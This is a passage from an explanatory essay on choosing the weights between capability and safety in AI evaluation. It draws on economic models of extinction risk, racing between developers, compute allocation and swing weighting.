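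The regulator's lack of information can thus triple the services given up to meet the same limit on danger. Gan reports risk and services separately without converting one into the other, so these figures again show how much service is lost by limiting risk, not how much weight each should get in a combined score.

Whether a policy raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe can also depend on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also leaves a dangerous model in operation for longer. Gan examines a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and gives 25 percent to safety research. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under ten other assumptions about how safety research works, it lowers the probability by 15 to 71 points.

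### When risk depends on the gap

In Gan's models, each unit of safety knowledge reduces danger by the same proportion at every level of capability. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety. There is no danger if the most advanced firm's capability is at or below a safety threshold. Above it, the danger stays the same or rises as the gap widens. The threshold advances at a fixed speed g, while each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1.

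No single pair of weights fits this situation. A capability gain adds no immediate risk if the firm stays short of the threshold, but the next gain of the same size may push the firm across it. If the hazard jumps at the threshold, V has no slope there. Risk depends on the difference between capability and safety, so raising both by one unit leaves it unchanged. Comparing the two requires a common unit, which ordinary test scores don't have.

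The weights also depend on competition. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), even two firms acting together would earn more by racing, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium.

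Between the cut-offs, both racing and a safe pace are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would earn more if both kept the safe pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms hold back at a much smaller hazard.

### Which inputs come from data?

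Only a few of the inputs to these models are measurements.

| Model | Inputs tied to data | Inputs that are judgments or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Value of a year of life, past growth | Annual risk of 1 or 2 percent, growth of 10 percent with AI, longer lives, the value of γ |
| Gan, both papers | Growth of computing power and its division between uses, checked loosely against industry figures | 75 percent risk, 18-month takeoff, effect of a pause, productivity of research, value of services |
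| Fudenberg and Koh | None | All |

Jones describes his annual risk rates as "completely made up". Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut that risk to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure comes from the same example, where it described a different policy. He also cites much lower estimates of the risk, including 25 percent from one group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

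Better data may not settle the question either. In the allocation model, extra computing power for safety should come from capability research if that research uses more than 64 percent of the total, and from customers if it uses less than 42 percent. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use after the takeoff. Gan cites estimates that capability research used about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025.

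### Asking people about swings

The other way to get a weight is to ask people. Decision analysts often use swing weighting, in which they ask people to compare full moves from the worst to the best value on each scale. For the worked example, the interviewer describes a candidate with the worst gain on both measures and asks whether raising capability from 1 to 10 or raising safety from 0 to 10 would be the better improvement.

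Suppose a respondent prefers the safety improvement, which gets 100 points, and rates the capability improvement at 75 by comparison. Safety is then worth 100/10 = 10 per point and capability 75/9 = 8.3 per point. One point of safety is therefore worth 10/8.3 = 1.2 points of capability, which gives w = 0.55, so B wins.

Munda and Nardo reject bare importance ratings as a source of weights. Such ratings also don't reflect how widely the candidates' gains vary. Someone who rates the importance of safety 9 out of 10 and capability 6 would probably give the same ratings whether the candidates' safety gains ran from 0 to 10 or from 9 to 10. But if each point is worth the same, a move from 9 to 10 should have a tenth of the value of a move from 0 to 10.

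The failed training run changed the winner under min-max normalisation by widening the capability range from 9 points to 30. Swing weights can also be adjusted for this change. A consistent respondent would rate the wider capability swing at 250 instead of 75, which would keep the exchange rate at 1.2. This only works if respondents adjust their answers, so the interviewer should check the result against a direct trade. At a rate of 1.2, for example, respondents should be indifferent between (7, 6) and (4, 8.5).

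Asking people for the weight works best when they know the outcomes from experience. A doctor can compare an assistant that refuses one harmless question in ten with one that gives an unsafe answer once in a thousand. Few people can say how much economic growth they would give up to lower the risk of extinction from 6 to 5 percent. A model helps with such questions because it can derive the answer from choices people do make. For example, economists estimate the value of life from how much extra pay people accept for a slightly more dangerous job.

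Jones has to assume that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should put more weight on safety than he does.

### Whose weights count?

People who agree on the facts may still want different weights without any of them being mistaken. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption for someone with average US consumption. It is as bad as losing 2.5 percent for someone who consumes half as much and 13 percent for someone who consumes twice as much. If AI brought 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the poorer person would want to continue and the richer one would want to stop.

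People who aren't born yet have interests too. With γ at 3, the highest risk of human extinction worth accepting for infinite consumption is 2.6 percent. When Jones gives the future more weight, it falls to 0.9 percent, because more would be lost if humanity ended. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 27 to 91 percent, because so many future people would live longer.

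Developers have another reason to differ from the public. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they also counted some of society's losses. Even a perfectly rational developer will therefore usually put too little weight on safety when the harms fall on other people.

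Averaging everyone's weights doesn't give a unique answer, because the result depends on whether we average the weights themselves or the exchange rates they imply. Suppose a developer sets w at 0.4 and a public panel sets it at 0.75. The average weight is 0.575, which selects B in the worked example. The corresponding exchange rates are 0.67 and 3, which average 1.83. That average is equivalent to w = 0.65, which selects D.

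A more defensible rule is to give the decision to whoever bears the consequences. If caution mainly leads to annoying refusals and a mistake would mainly harm the same user, the user's weight should count. If a mistake could help someone attack a power grid, the people exposed to it never agreed to the trade, so the public should set the limit through law or regulation. The developer's own weight is appropriate for costs that only the developer bears, such as the expense of running a slower model. Many real cases are mixed, as when a hospital chooses a medical assistant but its patients bear the risk.

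### When the range is too wide

The main objection to calculated weights is that they are subject to all the uncertainty about p and about what safety research achieves. To get a rough measure of that uncertainty, suppose a lab could add a month of ordinary safety research at the start of the takeoff without delaying anything. Combining V = (1 − p)B with Gan's assumption about how knowledge reduces hazard gives the rise in B worth as much as that month. The table's columns cover the estimates of p that Gan cites, and the rows cover the range of productivity he tests.

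| Productivity of safety research | p = 5% | p = 25% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the assumed value | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| The assumed value | 0.4% | 2.4% | 12% |
| Twice the assumed value | 0.8% | 4.7% | 25% |

The largest figure is more than 500 times the smallest. The month of research is worthwhile in all nine cells if it costs 0.03 percent of B, in three if it costs 3 percent, and in none if it costs 30 percent. At 3 percent, the model isn't enough to make the decision without an estimate of how likely each cell is.

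Someone willing to do that can still get a single answer. If all nine cells are equally likely, the right method is to average V across them, once with the extra research and once without it, and compare the two averages. This gives 2.8 percent, so giving up 3 percent is slightly too much. (Averaging the nine percentages instead gives 5.2 percent and the opposite decision, but it doesn't account for a rise in B being worth less when a catastrophe is likely.) If new evidence ruled out the lowest row, the answer would rise to 4.0 percent and the research would be worth doing.

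Defenders of these models can reply that some conclusions hold across the whole range. In Gan's allocation model, the rule for whether to take computing power from customers or capability research is the same whether p is 25 or 75 percent, because p scales the benefit of both sources equally. Gan also tested rules that fix each use's share before anyone knows how safety research works. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best rule tested. If safety research might also speed up capability, the loss at the main budget could reach 5.9 points under one assumption about customers.

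That is good evidence that a regulator can choose a sensible policy without knowing p, at least within Gan's scenario. It doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether w is 0.55 or 0.65, since B wins in one case and D in the other. None of these models connects a point on a safety test to a change in p, so an evaluator would have to guess that relationship too.
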